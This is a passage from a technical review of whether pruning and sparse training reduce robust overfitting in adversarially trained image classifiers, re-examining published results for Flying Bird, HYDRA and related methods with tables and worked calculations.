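Flying Bird+ has a smaller drop than Flying Bird in most comparisons, but possibly only because it ends up with fewer weights. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Flying Bird at 90% sparsity needs only slightly more operations than the finished Flying Bird+ network labelled 80%, and Flying Bird has the smaller drop (2.87 points compared with 4.19). The match is imperfect because Flying Bird+ is a larger network for part of training.

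### Does it matter which weights remain?

The next table gives the late drops for the static masks, again under twenty-step PGD.

| Static mask | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10: 80% / 90% / 95% | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100: 80% / 90% | VGG-16, CIFAR-10: 80% / 90% | VGG-16, CIFAR-100: 80% / 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (dense) | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.60 | 4.70 |
| Random | 5.35 / 2.12 / 1.46 | 5.09 / 2.61 | 5.81 / 4.00 | 6.62 / 5.15 |
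| One-shot magnitude | 5.14 / 3.20 / 0.85 | 4.94 / 3.07 | 4.71 / 4.50 | 6.66 / 4.80 |
| SNIP | 4.02 / 1.64 / 1.46 | 3.06 / 1.64 | 4.86 / 3.49 | 5.51 / 2.62 |
| GraSP | 4.85 / 1.76 / 1.43 | 4.58 / 2.09 | 5.57 / 3.84 | 6.55 / 4.57 |
| SynFlow | 4.26 / 2.06 / 0.71 | 2.79 / 0.83 | 3.15 / 1.75 | 5.35 / 3.70 |
| IGQ | 4.38 / 1.69 / 1.26 | 3.80 / 1.35 | 4.32 / 2.67 | 6.16 / 3.99 |
| Robust Bird | 4.08 / 2.53 / 1.05 | 4.72 / 1.69 | 6.03 / 2.96 | 5.98 / 3.61 |

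In ResNet-18, every mask reduces the late drop, even a random one. A small dense network with as many weights also has a smaller drop than the full network, so much of the effect seems to come from having fewer weights rather than from which ones are kept. The choice may still matter somewhat. On CIFAR-100 at 90% sparsity, for example, the drop is 0.83 points with SynFlow and 3.07 with one-shot magnitude pruning.

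Robust Bird doesn't stand out on this measure. On CIFAR-10, it reduces the drop by 3.41 points at 80% sparsity and 4.96 at 90%. The paper gives the reduction as 2.53 to 4.08 points, but those figures are the drops that remain. The type of training used to find the mask also makes little difference to the drop. On CIFAR-100 at 90% sparsity, the drop was 2.43 points with a mask from ordinary training, 2.27 from single-step adversarial training and 2.38 from PGD training. At 95%, the drops were 0.65, 1.04 and 0.67 points, respectively.

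Flying Bird starts from an IGQ mask, so comparing the two shows the effect of letting the mask change. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the late drop is larger with Flying Bird, at 5.25 points against 4.38 at 80% sparsity and 2.87 against 1.69 at 90%. On CIFAR-100, it is larger by 0.84 points at 80% and 1.22 at 90%. We would expect this if access to more of the dense network's connections helped a sparse network to memorise. But three results don't fit this explanation, because Flying Bird has the smaller drop in VGG-16 at 80% on both datasets and, by only 0.1 points, in ResNet-18 at 95% on CIFAR-10.

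Other design choices seem to matter less. Chen and colleagues tried six ways of dividing Flying Bird+'s starting connections among the layers of a ResNet-18, and the drop on CIFAR-10 ranged from 1.61 to 2.88 points. Varying the interval between mask updates from 100 to 10,000 batches gave drops of 1.30 to 2.80 points, with no steady trend. All these drops are far smaller than the dense network's 7.49 points.

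### Do stronger attacks give the same result?

Chen and colleagues repeated the test with AutoAttack, comparing a dense ResNet-18 with versions at 80% sparsity. On CIFAR-10, the late drop was 5.82 points for the dense network, 3.45 for Robust Bird and 3.98 for Flying Bird. The paper reports a drop of 3.17 for Flying Bird+, but the accuracies it lists, 47.06% and 44.09%, differ by 2.97. On CIFAR-100, the drop was 5.48 points for the dense network, 3.29 for Robust Bird, 3.30 for Flying Bird and 2.59 for Flying Bird+.

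At 80% sparsity, Flying Bird+ cuts the drop on CIFAR-10 by about half under AutoAttack, much as it does under PGD. Since AutoAttack includes a search that doesn't use gradients, gradient masking is unlikely to explain the improvement. But the best methods for dense networks reduce the drop more. In Wang and colleagues' tests with a similar architecture, adversarial weight perturbation nearly eliminated it under AutoAttack. Chen and colleagues give no AutoAttack results at 90% or 95% sparsity, where the drop under PGD was smallest.

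The paper's other two checks are less informative. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, the drop fell from 9.63 points for the dense network to 0.43 for Robust Bird, 3.22 for Flying Bird and 2.17 for Flying Bird+. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 9.62 points to 0.91, 3.87 and 1.96 respectively. However, the attack was weak as run in the paper, since the dense CIFAR-10 network's best checkpoint still classified 75.76% of the images correctly, compared with 47.41% under AutoAttack.

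They also attacked the networks with images made to fool a different model. Every network, including the dense one, was more accurate on these images at the end of training than at its best checkpoint. Such transferred attacks evidently don't detect robust overfitting, so they can't show whether sparsity reduces it.

### Where sparsity makes the drop larger

With VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, all seven static masks at 80% sparsity made robust overfitting worse. The dense network's robust accuracy dropped by 4.70 points, while the drops with static masks ranged from 5.35 points with SynFlow to 6.66 with one-shot magnitude pruning. Flying Bird left the drop almost unchanged at 4.79, and only Flying Bird+ reduced it, to 3.90. At 90% sparsity, random masks and one-shot magnitude pruning still had larger drops than the dense network, and Flying Bird had about the same drop. SNIP had the smallest, at 2.62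 points.

Chen and colleagues nevertheless conclude from their VGG-16 results that both static and dynamic sparsity mitigate robust overfitting. But at 80% sparsity, the level they chose for the main comparison, Robust Bird had a larger drop than the dense network on both datasets. Its drop was 6.03 points on CIFAR-10, compared with 5.60 for the dense network, and 5.98 points on CIFAR-100.

The WideResNet-34-10 is also an important exception, because wide networks are closer to the ones that hold robustness records. Its late drop on CIFAR-10 rose from 7.90 points in the dense network to 8.55 with Flying Bird and 8.52 with Flying Bird+, both at 80% sparsity. At 90% sparsity, the drop was still slightly larger than the dense network's with Flying Bird, at 8.11 points, but slightly smaller with Flying Bird+, at 7.33. The paper's discussion of these runs reports a smaller robust generalisation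 gap but doesn't mention the late drop.

One likely reason is that a WideResNet still has about 4.6 million weights at 90% sparsity, compared with about 46 million when dense. A ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights when dense, still has 4.5 million at 60% sparsity. Flying Bird didn't reduce the drop at that level either. The drop was 7.62 points, compared with 7.49 for the dense ResNet-18. If the drop depends on the number of remaining weights, a WideResNet would need about 95% sparsity to match a ResNet-18 at 80%, and nearly 98% to match one at 90%. Chen and colleagues didn't test a WideResNet at those levels.

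At 60% sparsity, Flying Bird reduced VGG-16's drop by 1.2 points on CIFAR-10 but increased it by 0.7 points on CIFAR-100. The network was the same, so the number of weights can't be the whole explanation. The sparsity needed to limit overfitting seems to depend on the data as well as the network.

### Sparse double descent

Pruning can increase overfitting at first, then reduce it as more weights are removed. He, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Double Descent*, found this pattern in ordinary training with mislabelled images. They gave random labels to 20%, 40% or 80% of the training images and trained a network, then repeatedly removed a fifth of its remaining weights and retrained it. They ran each experiment with three or five random seeds. The networks included a small fully connected one on MNIST and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

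As sparsity increases, test accuracy at the end of training goes through four phases:

1. In the Light Phase, the network has weights to spare and performs about as well as the dense one.
2. In the Critical Phase, it can only just fit the training labels. Test accuracy falls, then begins to recover as training accuracy starts to drop.
3. In the Sweet Phase, test accuracy rises well above its earlier low point.
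4. In the Collapsed Phase, too few weights remain, and accuracy falls on both the training and test sets.

A common explanation for double descent is that a dense network can fit a wrong label without changing its other predictions much. A network with barely enough weights to fit the same label has to distort its predictions more widely. A network with even fewer weights can't fit the wrong labels and has to rely on patterns that many images share.

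The pattern appeared with magnitude, gradient-based and random pruning, and with several ways of retraining. With more wrong labels, the Critical Phase came at lower sparsity and the Sweet Phase generally at higher sparsity, usually above 90%. Networks with new random starting weights went through the phases at lower sparsity than lottery tickets with the same mask, and could therefore outperform them at some sparsity levels.

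Double descent appears mainly in accuracy at the end of training. The best test accuracy during a run mostly rises from the Light Phase into the early Sweet Phase, with a slight dip in between. The gap between best and final accuracy is therefore large in the Critical Phase, which could explain why moderate pruning sometimes increases the late drop in adversarial training.

However, He and colleagues didn't use adversarial training, and they saw no clear double descent without wrong labels. They suggest that the Critical Phase may be too narrow to notice without them, or that other effects of pruning may hide it. Dong and colleagues argue that adversarial training creates its own label noise, which may link it to He and colleagues' results.

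Chen and colleagues' VGG-16 results on CIFAR-100 roughly fit the expected pattern, with robust accuracy falling and then rising as sparsity increases. The dense network ended training with 18.06% robust accuracy. At 80% sparsity, all seven static masks ended lower, between 15.76% and 17.83%. At 90%, all seven ended higher than they had at 80%, and four beat the dense network, with SNIP the highest at 20.30%. Random variation between runs is unlikely to move all seven in the same direction twice.

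This suggests a double descent curve, but two levels of sparsity are too few to establish one. The dynamic methods also fit the curve less well. With Flying Bird+ at 40% and 60% sparsity, final accuracy was only about 0.2 points below the dense network's, and the late drop grew mainly because the peak was higher. In the WideResNet, final accuracy barely changed at 80% sparsity. A proper test would require adversarially training networks at many closely spaced sparsity levels, with several seeds, and recording both checkpoints along with robust accuracy on the training set. No such experiment seems to have been published.

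Work by He and colleagues also casts doubt on one explanation for the benefit of high sparsity. Chen and colleagues attribute the benefit partly to flatter minima, based on plots of the loss around their trained networks. He and colleagues object that networks with different numbers of weights are hard to compare this way, so they tested the explanation indirectly. They trained a sparse ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with 40% wrong labels, restored the removed weights at zero and continued training at a learning rate of 0.001. If the sparse network had been in a broad, flat region of the dense network's loss, such small steps should have kept it there.

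Instead, it left the region and overfitted severely, and networks that had been sparser tended to end in sharper minima. In that setting, the mask seems to have limited overfitting only for as long as it was in place. He and colleagues propose that it keeps the network close to its starting weights, which they measure by the distance

$$D=\|w_{\mathrm{start}}-w_{\mathrm{end}}\|_2,$$

counting removed weights as zero at the end. On MNIST, this distance peaked near the sparsity where test accuracy was lowest. The peak was much less distinct on CIFAR, perhaps because rescaling the layers of a network can change the distance without changing any of its predictions. The evidence for this explanation is a correlation, since they didn't control the distance directly.

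### Have other researchers replicated the result?

A limited search of preprints up to October 2026 found no independent study that repeats Chen and colleagues' measurements of the late drop. The closest is *Are Sparse Neural Networks Better Hard Sample Learners?* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which compared dense networks with several kinds of sparse ones, training VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 against PGD. At 90% sparsity, most sparse networks had higher accuracy under attack than the dense one and similar accuracy on unaltered images. With half the training data, most sparse networks still had higher accuracy under attack.

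Sparse evolutionary training (SET), which repeatedly removes small weights and adds new connections at random, gave the best results by a small margin. On CIFAR-100, one-shot magnitude pruning and lottery tickets were slightly less robust than the other sparse networks. In Chen and colleagues' results for the same network, dataset and sparsity, one-shot magnitude pruning had the largest late drop of any method.

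These results independently support the claim that a very sparse network can be more robust at the end of training. They don't show that it overfits less, because Xiao and colleagues evaluated only the final checkpoint. A sparse network could end up more robust because its robust accuracy fell less after the peak or because its peak was higher.

In experiments without attacks, Xiao and colleagues trained networks on only the hardest images, ranked by how far a trained network's predictions were from the correct labels. With the hardest 30% of the training set, SET and SNIP clearly outperformed dense networks at high sparsity. This fits the idea that sparse networks memorise difficult images less, but Lee and colleagues found that hard images affect ordinary and adversarial training differently.

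More recent work doesn't settle the question. *Lottery Tickets Are Not Deployment Tickets* (Kim, 2026) cites Chen and colleagues for the smaller generalisation gap, but measures robustness as accuracy on corrupted rather than adversarial images. In several of Kim's comparisons, lottery tickets that matched a dense network's accuracy on clean images were less accurate than the dense network on corrupted ones.

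## Do sparse robust models generalise better, or do they only fit the training set less?

Kim cites the largest reduction in the robust generalisation gap that Chen and colleagues report. At 80% sparsity, a ResNet-18 trained with Flying Bird+ on CIFAR-100 had a gap 34.44 points smaller than the dense network's. In these experiments, most of the reduction comes from lower training accuracy rather than higher test accuracy. Most of the sparse networks do end training with higher robust test accuracy than the dense ones, but stopping the dense network early usually works at least as well.

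### Splitting the gap into two parts

The paper's tables list robust test accuracy and the gap between training and test accuracy, so adding the two gives robust training accuracy. The paper doesn't specify which checkpoint the gap belongs to. It can't be the best checkpoint, because the dense WideResNet's robust test accuracy there is 54.73%, and adding its gap of 52.60 points would give a training accuracy of 107%. Adding the gap to the final checkpoint's 46.83% gives 99.43%, so the calculations below assume that the gap belongs to the final checkpoint.

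For the dense ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, robust training accuracy is 43.61 + 38.82 = 82.43%. For Flying Bird+ at 90% sparsity, it is 49.27 + 15.16 = 64.43%. The reduction in the gap then splits as follows:

$$\underbrace{38.82-15.16}_{23.66}=\underbrace{(82.43-64.43)}_{18.00}+\underbrace{(49.27-43.61)}_{5.66}$$

About three quarters of the reduction in the gap between training and test accuracy under attack comes from lower training accuracy. Under attack, the sparse network correctly classifies about 8,100 fewer of the 45,000 training images than the dense network, and 566 more of the 10,000 test images.

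The next table repeats the calculation for Flying Bird+ with other networks and datasets. Accuracies are in per cent, under twenty-step PGD.

| Network, dataset and sparsity | Training accuracy, dense → sparse | Final test accuracy, dense → sparse | Reduction in gap (points) | Share from lower training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, 80% | 82.43 → 71.40 | 43.61 → 47.51 | 14.93 | 74% |
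| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, 90% | 82.43 → 64.43 | 43.61 → 49.27 | 23.66 | 76% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, 95% | 82.43 → 58.11 | 43.61 → 48.84 | 29.55 | 82% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100, 80% | 74.18 → 43.49 | 19.62 → 23.37 | 34.44 | 89% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet, 80% | 52.60 → 32.35 | 15.76 → 19.11 | 23.60 | 86% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10, 80% | 70.73 → 62.99 | 42.73 → 45.24 | 10.25 | 76% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100, 80% | 81.24 → 53.65 | 18.06 → 19.02 | 28.55 | 97% |
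| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10, 80% | 99.43 → 93.55 | 46.83 → 46.82 | 5.87 | 100% |

The 34.44-point reduction consists of a 30.69-point fall in training accuracy and a 3.75-point rise in test accuracy. (The paper's introduction describes the gap as shrinking from 28.00–63.18% to 4.43–34.44%. The second range is actually the size of the reductions. The gaps that remain at 80% sparsity run from 13.24 to 48.19 points.)

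The gap between training and test accuracy can shrink even when a network gets worse on both sets. With VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, all seven static masks at 80% sparsity narrowed the gap, by 9.59 to 22.76 points, but the networks all finished with lower robust test accuracy than the dense one. A random mask, for example, reduced training accuracy from 81.24% to 66.91% and test accuracy from 18.06% to 15.76%, which narrowed the gap by 12 points.

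In the WideResNet, the gap between training and test accuracy shrinks only because training accuracy falls. At 80% sparsity, the network still classifies 93.55% of its training images correctly under attack, more than the dense ResNet-18 does, despite having fewer weights (about 9 million versus 11 million). This fits the idea that it still has too many weights for pruning to shrink its late drop in test accuracy. The largest reduction in the gap that Chen and colleagues report for this network is 13.14 points, which must be at 90% sparsity. Final test accuracy there was at most 0.08 points above the dense WideResNet's, so almost all of that reduction also comes from lower training accuracy.

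### Is the lost training accuracy worth anything?

A fall in training accuracy does no harm if the network's new errors are all on images it had memorised. Chen and colleagues found some evidence of this using attacks transferred from another model. These attacks are weak, so accuracy under them is close to standard accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the dense ResNet-18 classified about 98% of the transferred training images correctly, while Flying Bird+ at 80% sparsity classified only about 79% correctly. On the test images, Flying Bird+ was slightly more accurate, at 53.56% compared with 52.15%, so the dense network's extra 19 points on the training set did not help it classify new images. On CIFAR-10, training accuracy fell by almost 5 points while test accuracy stayed practically the same.

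In ResNet-18, sparsity narrows the gap between training and test robustness by lowering the first and raising the second, as Lee and colleagues' label smoothing did, although the test improvement is small compared with the training drop. That improvement still counts in favour of sparsity, because Rice and colleagues' strong ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties also closed the gap but made the network much worse on the test set.

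Removing more weights eventually lowers test accuracy as well as training accuracy. Between 90% and 95% sparsity, Flying Bird+ loses another 6.3 points of training accuracy on CIFAR-10, and its final test accuracy falls slightly instead of rising. Networks that are small before pruning reach this point at much lower sparsity. *HYDRA* (2020), a study of pruning for robust networks, reports that a small network called VGG4 kept only 74% of its dense version's robust accuracy at 75% sparsity.

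### Sparse networks against an early-stopped dense one

Sparse networks lose most of their gains in final test accuracy when compared with the dense network's best checkpoint, which early stopping can recover almost exactly. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent under twenty-step PGD, with both sparse methods at 80% sparsity.

| Network and dataset | Dense, best | Flying Bird, best | Flying Bird+, best | Flying Bird+, final |
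|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 51.10 | 51.62 | 51.70 | 47.51 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 26.93 | 26.64 | 26.66 | 23.37 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 20.84 | 20.34 | 20.36 | 19.11 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 48.33 | 48.43 | 48.25 | 45.24 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 22.76 | 22.75 | 22.92 | 19.02 |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 | 54.73 | 55.34 | 55.34 | 46.82 |

Flying Bird+ has a higher peak accuracy than the dense network in three of the six rows and a lower one in the other three, with an average difference of less than 0.1 points. Chen and colleagues highlight the 0.60-point gain on CIFAR-10, but that is within the noise, since their two peak accuracies for Robust Bird at 90% sparsity on CIFAR-100 differ by 1.18 points (25.83% and 24.65%) with apparently the same settings.

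The final sparse networks are all less robust than the early-stopped dense ones. The most robust final ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Flying Bird+ at 90% sparsity, reaches 49.27% robust accuracy, 1.83 points below the dense network's best checkpoint. Its standard accuracy is higher (82.65% compared with 81.15%), so someone who cares more about unaltered images might still prefer it. Early stopping is still worthwhile for a sparse network, because its best checkpoint is more robust than its final one.

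Sparse networks show no clear advantage over dense ones under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, the best checkpoints score 47.41% for the dense network, 47.55% for Flying Bird, 47.06% for Flying Bird+ and 45.90% for Robust Bird. On CIFAR-100, the dense network scores 23.16%, higher than all three sparse networks, which range from 21.29% to 22.90%. By contrast, in Wang and colleagues' tests, adversarial weight perturbation raised the best checkpoint's AutoAttack accuracy by about 2.6 points over nearly the same dense baseline.

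Moderate sparsity may raise peak robust accuracy slightly. At both 40% and 60% sparsity, Flying Bird+ had a higher best accuracy under PGD than the dense network in all four combinations of ResNet-18 or VGG-16 with CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The gains were 0.15 to 0.80 points at 40% and 0.02 to 0.85 points at 60%. Each result comes from a single run, and the eight comparisons are not independent because both sparsity levels share the same dense baselines. These sparsity levels also do little to reduce the late drop in robust accuracy, so any gain in the peak probably has a different cause.

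More recently, *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) reports that networks at 80% sparsity withstood FGSM and PGD better than dense ones at nearly every attack strength. However, its method trains networks to recognise objects in unfamiliar styles of picture, apparently without adversarial training, so it doesn't compare sparse networks with an early-stopped robust dense network.

### The small dense control

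If sparsity works only by limiting how much a network can fit, a small dense network with the same number of weights should do just as well. Chen and colleagues tested this. At the size that matches 90% sparsity, the small dense ResNet-18 had a late drop of 1.33 points and a gap of 13.86. Both are better than Flying Bird+'s 1.61 and 15.16, but the small dense network's best checkpoint reached only 46.81% robust accuracy, compared with 50.88% for Flying Bird+.

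The comparison is unfair to the small network because it uses only 3.1% of the full network's operations, while Flying Bird+ uses 8.6%. A fairer comparison is with the larger of the small dense networks, which matches 80% sparsity and uses 9.0%. The table shows both, along with several ResNet-18s at 90% sparsity on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Operations per image (% of dense) | Robust training accuracy (%) | Best robust test accuracy (%) | Final robust test accuracy (%) |
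|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dense network | 100 | 82.43 | 51.10 | 43.61 |
| Small dense, matched to 80% | 9.0 | 65.86 | 49.04 | 44.18 |
| Small dense, matched to 90% | 3.1 | 59.34 | 46.81 | 45.48 |
| Random mask | 10.0 | 60.08 | 47.09 | 44.97 |
| IGQ | 18.3 | 64.00 | 49.74 | 48.05 |
| Flying Bird | 18.3 | 68.17 | 50.97 | 48.10 |
| Flying Bird+ | 8.6 | 64.43 | 50.88 | 49.27 |

Flying Bird+ and the larger small dense network use similar amounts of computation and fit the training set about equally well, at 64.43% and 65.86%. On the test set, Flying Bird+ is 1.84 points more robust at its best checkpoint and 5.09 points more robust at the end of training. Less fitting can't explain this difference, so it is the best evidence in the paper that a sparse network can generalise better. The comparison slightly favours Flying Bird+, which is larger for part of training. On CIFAR-100, Flying Bird+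 at 80% sparsity and the small dense network with the same initial number of weights both fit about 43.6% of the training images, and Flying Bird+ finishes 1.54 points ahead on the test set.

Making a wide network sparse isn't enough to produce the advantage. A random mask with the same sparsity in every layer does about as well as the small dense network with the same number of weights, even though it uses three times as much computation and keeps all of the original network's channels.

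IGQ differs from a random mask only in how many weights each layer keeps, yet its best accuracy is 2.65 points higher and its final accuracy is 3.08 points higher. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from dividing the weights sensibly among the layers, rather than from identifying which individual weights matter. IGQ's division also allows more computation, which may account for part of the gain. Flying Bird begins from the same starting point but lets the connections change, which adds another 1.23 points to the best accuracy but almost nothing to the final accuracy.

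The division of weights among layers matters even when connections can move during training. Flying Bird+ peaked at 49.09% when it started with equal sparsity in every layer, at 50.88% with IGQ's division and at 51.30% with SNIP's. Chen and colleagues conclude that the pattern of connections matters as well as the number of weights, which their results support if "pattern" includes how many weights each layer has.

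A separate comparison found no such advantage. *Robust Mixture of Expert Training* (2023), a paper on networks that use only some of their parts for each image, includes dense, small dense and sparse baselines trained adversarially on CIFAR-10. The small dense and sparse baselines use the same amount of computation, about a quarter of the dense network's. Robust accuracy is in per cent.

| Network | Attack | Dense | Small dense | Sparse |
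|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Main attack | 50.97 | 48.22 | 48.29 |
| ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | 46.29 | 43.79 | 43.18 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Main attack | 52.35 | 50.92 | 48.69 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | AutoAttack | 46.49 | 44.69 | 44.50 |

The sparse networks match the small dense ones in two of the four comparisons, within uncertainties of 0.1 to 0.2 points, and are worse in the other two. Both are clearly less robust than the larger dense networks. These results are consistent with those of Chen and colleagues, whose masks ranged from no better than a small dense network to several points better. A sparse network therefore has no automatic advantage over a narrower dense one.

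### Wider networks and double descent

The results for the small dense networks seem to conflict with Rice and colleagues' finding that robust overfitting occurs at every width. They varied the width because two ways of fitting the training set more closely seemed to have opposite effects. Longer training lowered robust test accuracy, while larger networks are usually thought to generalise better.

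They found that the two changes have separate effects. As width increased, robust test error at the end of training fell, rose and then fell again, the double descent pattern that He and colleagues later observed with pruning. Unlike in ordinary training, the rise came well before the networks were large enough to fit all their training images. Beyond a width factor of about 5, the final networks kept improving as they got wider. The best checkpoint also improved with width. Double descent and robust overfitting can therefore occur together.

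The small dense network probably loses only 1.33 points because it is much smaller than the networks for which Rice and colleagues give figures. A WideResNet-28-10 has about 36 million weights, and the number grows roughly with the square of the width. The small dense ResNet-18 that matches 90% sparsity has about 1.1 million, roughly as many as a WideResNet-28 with a width factor below 2. Its robust training accuracy is only 59%, so it has less opportunity to overfit. A dense network with twice as many weights already loses 4.86 points.

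The late drop therefore probably grows with network size at first, as networks become able to memorise, and then levels off or shrinks a little. This would fit the slightly smaller drop Rice and colleagues saw in their widest network. The two studies used different architectures, so nobody has yet measured the drop across the full range of sizes in one experiment.

Both studies found that small networks have lower peak accuracy. The three small dense ResNet-18s, sized to match sparsities of 80%, 90% and 95%, had best accuracies of 49.04%, 46.81% and 45.99%, compared with 51.10% for the full network. Shrinking a network can therefore reduce the late drop and the gap while also lowering the best accuracy it reaches.

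Rice and colleagues also found that, at every width, the best checkpoint fitted the training images less well than the final one did. So for a given network, stopping before it fits the training set closely improves robustness on new images. Making the network too small to fit them closely also lowers training accuracy, but the network then fails to learn patterns that would have been useful on new images. A sparse network with well-chosen connections falls between the two in peak accuracy. At 90% sparsity, Flying Bird+ peaks only 0.22 points below the full dense network, while the small dense network peaks 4.29 points below it.

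With a limited number of weights, a wide sparse network may reach a higher peak than a narrow dense one. Flying Bird's WideResNet at 80% sparsity reached 55.34%, over four points more than the dense ResNet-18, with slightly fewer weights. But the sparse WideResNet probably needs at least twice as much computation, because a dense one needs about ten times as many operations as a ResNet-18. It is also deeper, so the difference isn't due to width and sparsity alone.

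### Adding sparsity to weight averaging and distillation

Since sparsity alone hardly raises peak robust accuracy, its value may depend on what it adds to other remedies. Chen and colleagues added Flying Bird+ to stochastic weight averaging and distillation, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They report that the networks became more robust than with those two methods alone, and they describe the combination as a new state of the art. The paper shows this comparison only in a chart of robust accuracy, with no table of the best and final checkpoints or the generalisation gap.

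The claim is plausible, but reducing the late drop in accuracy can't be the main source of any gain, because self-distillation with weight averaging had already nearly eliminated that drop in Wang and colleagues' tests. Sparsity would also have to raise peak accuracy, which it did not reliably do on its own. It could do so by making weight averaging more effective. According to Rebuffi and colleagues, averaging works best when successive checkpoints are equally accurate. A sparse network's accuracy declines less after the peak, so more of its later checkpoints would be worth averaging.

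If that explanation is correct, weight averaging should help sparse networks more than dense ones. Testing this would require training dense and sparse networks, each with and without weight averaging, on several seeds, and evaluating the best checkpoint from each run with AutoAttack.

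## Does a robust network stay robust when it is pruned after training?

Most of the sparse networks discussed so far were sparse throughout adversarial training. A more common approach is to train a dense network adversarially, prune it, and then train the remaining weights further. This is usually done to make the network smaller while keeping it robust, not to reduce robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, most of these methods lose at most about four points of robust accuracy at 90% sparsity, but many lose far more at 99%.

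### How HYDRA chooses the weights

Magnitude pruning keeps the largest weights, whether or not they help the network resist attacks. *HYDRA* instead learns how much each weight matters for robustness:

1. Train a dense network adversarially for 100 epochs.
2. Freeze its weights and give each one an importance score, initially proportional to the weight itself.
3. For 20 epochs, attack the pruned network with PGD and adjust only the scores to lower its loss.
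4. In each layer, keep the weights with the largest scores, ignoring their signs.
5. Fine-tune the remaining weights with adversarial training, starting from their values in the dense network.

In the third step, HYDRA looks for scores s that solve

$$\min_s\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}L\big(\theta\odot M(s),\,x+\delta,\,y\big)\Big],$$

where M(s) is the mask that keeps the highest-scoring weights. A mask entry is either 0 or 1, so a small change in a score usually has no effect on the loss, and the true gradient is zero. The algorithm gets around this by pretending that the mask entry changes by the same amount as the score. At each step, the size of score i then changes by

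$$-\eta\,g_i\,\theta_i,$$

where gᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the masked weight.

Suppose half the weights must be pruned from a layer with weights 0.8, −0.5, 0.3 and 0.05. Divided by the largest weight, the starting scores have sizes 1, 0.625, 0.375 and 0.0625, so the first mask keeps 0.8 and −0.5. (HYDRA also multiplies by a constant for each layer, omitted here.) If the gradients for −0.5 and 0.3 are −0.4 and −0.9 and the learning rate is 0.1, the score of −0.5 shrinks by 0.02 per step and the score of 0.3 grows by 0.027. If the gradients stayed the same, the scores would be 0.505 and 0.537 after six steps, and 0.3 would replace −0.5 in the network.

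Robust accuracy depends heavily on the starting scores. With random starting scores, a VGG-16 at 90% sparsity reached about 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, lower than with magnitude pruning. The table compares the methods under 50-step PGD with ten random restarts, at ε = 8/255.

| Network and method | Dense | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, sparse from the start | 51.9 | 45.6 | 42.3 | 24.6 |
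| VGG-16, magnitude pruning | 51.9 | 47.7 | 45.2 | 34.1 |
| VGG-16, HYDRA | 51.9 | 49.5 | 48.7 | 41.7 |
| WideResNet-28-4, magnitude pruning | 57.2 | 53.8 | 48.8 | 36.1 |
| WideResNet-28-4, HYDRA | 57.2 | 55.2 | 54.2 | 47.3 |

HYDRA's lead over magnitude pruning grows with sparsity, reaching 7.6 points for VGG-16 and 11.2 for the WideResNet. HYDRA also did better on ImageNet, where a ResNet-50 at 95% sparsity scored 21.4% with HYDRA and 19.6% with magnitude pruning. Both scores were far below the dense network's 32.0%.

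These tests are fairly strong. Under AutoAttack, the dense VGG-16 scored 48.3% and the 95% sparse one scored 44.8%. Pruning therefore lowered accuracy by 3.5 points, close to the 3.2-point drop under PGD, so there is no sign that the pruned network's robustness is specific to PGD.

However, these results provide little evidence about robust overfitting, because the CIFAR-10 networks in the table were trained on 500,000 extra pseudo-labelled images. In Rebuffi and colleagues' experiments, adding that many images eliminated the late drop in robust accuracy even without pruning.

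A separate comparison used plain PGD training without the extra images. The dense VGG-16 had 44.2% robust accuracy, and HYDRA's pruned versions had 45.1% at 90% sparsity and 44.7% at 95%. Pruning may have improved the network slightly, or the dense network may have overfitted and then recovered some robustness during the mask search and fine-tuning. The paper gives only one robust accuracy per network, which isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

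### Does sparsity cost more robustness than accuracy?

*HYDRA* also compares how much accuracy networks lose to sparsity under ordinary and adversarial training. At 75% sparsity, VGG4 kept 74% of its dense version's robust accuracy when trained at ε = 8/255 and 79% when trained at 2/255. With ordinary training, it kept 92% of its standard accuracy. Every network in this experiment was sparse from the start rather than pruned after training. VGG4 also has only 460,000 weights when dense, and larger networks lost less accuracy.

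More recent results on Tiny-ImageNet show the same pattern for a larger network pruned after training. Schmolli and colleagues used HYDRA to prune conventional VGG-11 networks before converting them to spiking ones. They trained the networks with TRADES at 2/255 and tested them with PGD. The table gives the conventional networks' accuracy in per cent, with the share of the dense network's accuracy they kept in brackets.

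| Sparsity | Standard accuracy | PGD, 2/255 | PGD, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 57.7 | 39.6 | 23.5 |
| 50% | 56.1 (97%) | 37.6 (95%) | 21.9 (93%) |
| 70% | 55.8 (97%) | 37.6 (95%) | 21.9 (93%) |
| 90% | 54.4 (94%) | 35.8 (90%) | 20.1 (86%) |
| 95% | 52.5 (91%) | 33.7 (85%) | 19.4 (83%) |

At every level of sparsity, the network keeps a smaller share of its robust accuracy than of its standard accuracy, and it keeps the smallest share under the stronger attack (4/255). The losses are more similar in percentage points. At 95% sparsity, the network loses 5.2 points of standard accuracy, 5.9 points of robust accuracy at 2/255, and 4.1 points at 4/255.

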